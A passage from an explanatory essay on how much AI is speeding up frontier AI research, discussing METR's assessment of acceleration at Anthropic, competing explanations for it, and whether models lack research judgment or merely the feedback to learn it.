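A research company provides a broader test, because its staff choose many of their own targets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its own successors).

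METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, which includes unreleased models. Scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI causes about 80% of the speed-up.

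Such a gain doesn't require models to have good research judgment. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting people and less by doing research on its own, although METR saw some signs that independent work would soon matter more. Suppose choosing questions and interpreting results takes a share j of a project's time and stays with people, while AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

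$$\frac{1}{j+\dfrac{1-j}{k}}$$

If j is 30% and k is 4, research becomes 2.1 times faster even though the models contribute no judgment. In this simple calculation, the speed-up could not exceed about 3.3 times, however fast the rest became. But faster experiments can also reduce the need for judgment. A team that can test ten ideas in a week has less need to know in advance which one is best, as long as it can measure the results. Testing many ideas works for a well-specified task, but not for a project like the hospital's, where results take months.

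People also remain central to research at OpenAI. Researchers there value their coding agents highly, but an agent can be very valuable even when someone else decides what it works on. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

The causes of Anthropic's speed-up are disputed. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's public graph in a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that it also fits a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Part of the apparent acceleration would then come from one new family of models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. He cites the economists Alex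 Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thinks that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. Outsiders cannot properly check this reasoning because, METR says, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about it.

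So the 80% figure depends largely on trust in METR. In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so the finding did not simply confirm its earlier opinion. METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its assessment of these limits several times during the investigation.

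### Slow feedback or a missing ability

One explanation for models' poor research judgment is that they have had little chance to learn this skill. A developer can run millions of programming exercises and get each result in seconds, but a research question may take years to prove worthwhile. If this is right, research judgment should still improve, but more slowly than programming.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures. These mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up in the same way. Another measure, which training had not targeted and on which models had no external tools, showed no similar acceleration, though there were too few early data to be sure.

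The uneven progress would also occur if models lacked something essential to research judgment, so it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Improvement over time is more informative. METR's scores for evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, which is hard to explain if models cannot make such judgments at all. But the designs may have improved because newer models knew more about existing evaluations or made fewer technical mistakes, not because they had a better sense of what is worth measuring. Improvement of this kind could stop before models match a good researcher.

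The speedrun does not fit the first explanation well, because its feedback is quick and the older agents still made mostly minor adjustments. One reason may be that fast feedback on results does not supply the experience from which people learn to choose ideas. The contest's public record contains 82 successful steps, but the contributors spent most of their time on failures. Training on that record exposes a model to the ideas that worked but to few of those that a sensible person tried and abandoned. The model would then resemble those in the star-shaped puzzle, which were shown the right path during training but never learned how to choose it.

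The model could also be missing local knowledge that a researcher has, such as which instrument gives unreliable readings or which result would persuade a sceptical colleague. Liu and colleagues found that specific details of this kind, such as exact ranges for laser pulse energy, were among the clues that a human had written a plan. A model given the same details might plan just as well, but someone would have to recognise that it needed them.

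A better test would train a model on old research proposals and their outcomes, including failures, then have the model and a group of experts rank newer proposals whose results the model could not have seen. If the experts did well but the model still did no better than chance after thousands of examples, the case that the model lacks the ability would be much stronger. The test would still leave out proposals that nobody funded, which have no results and may include some of the best questions.
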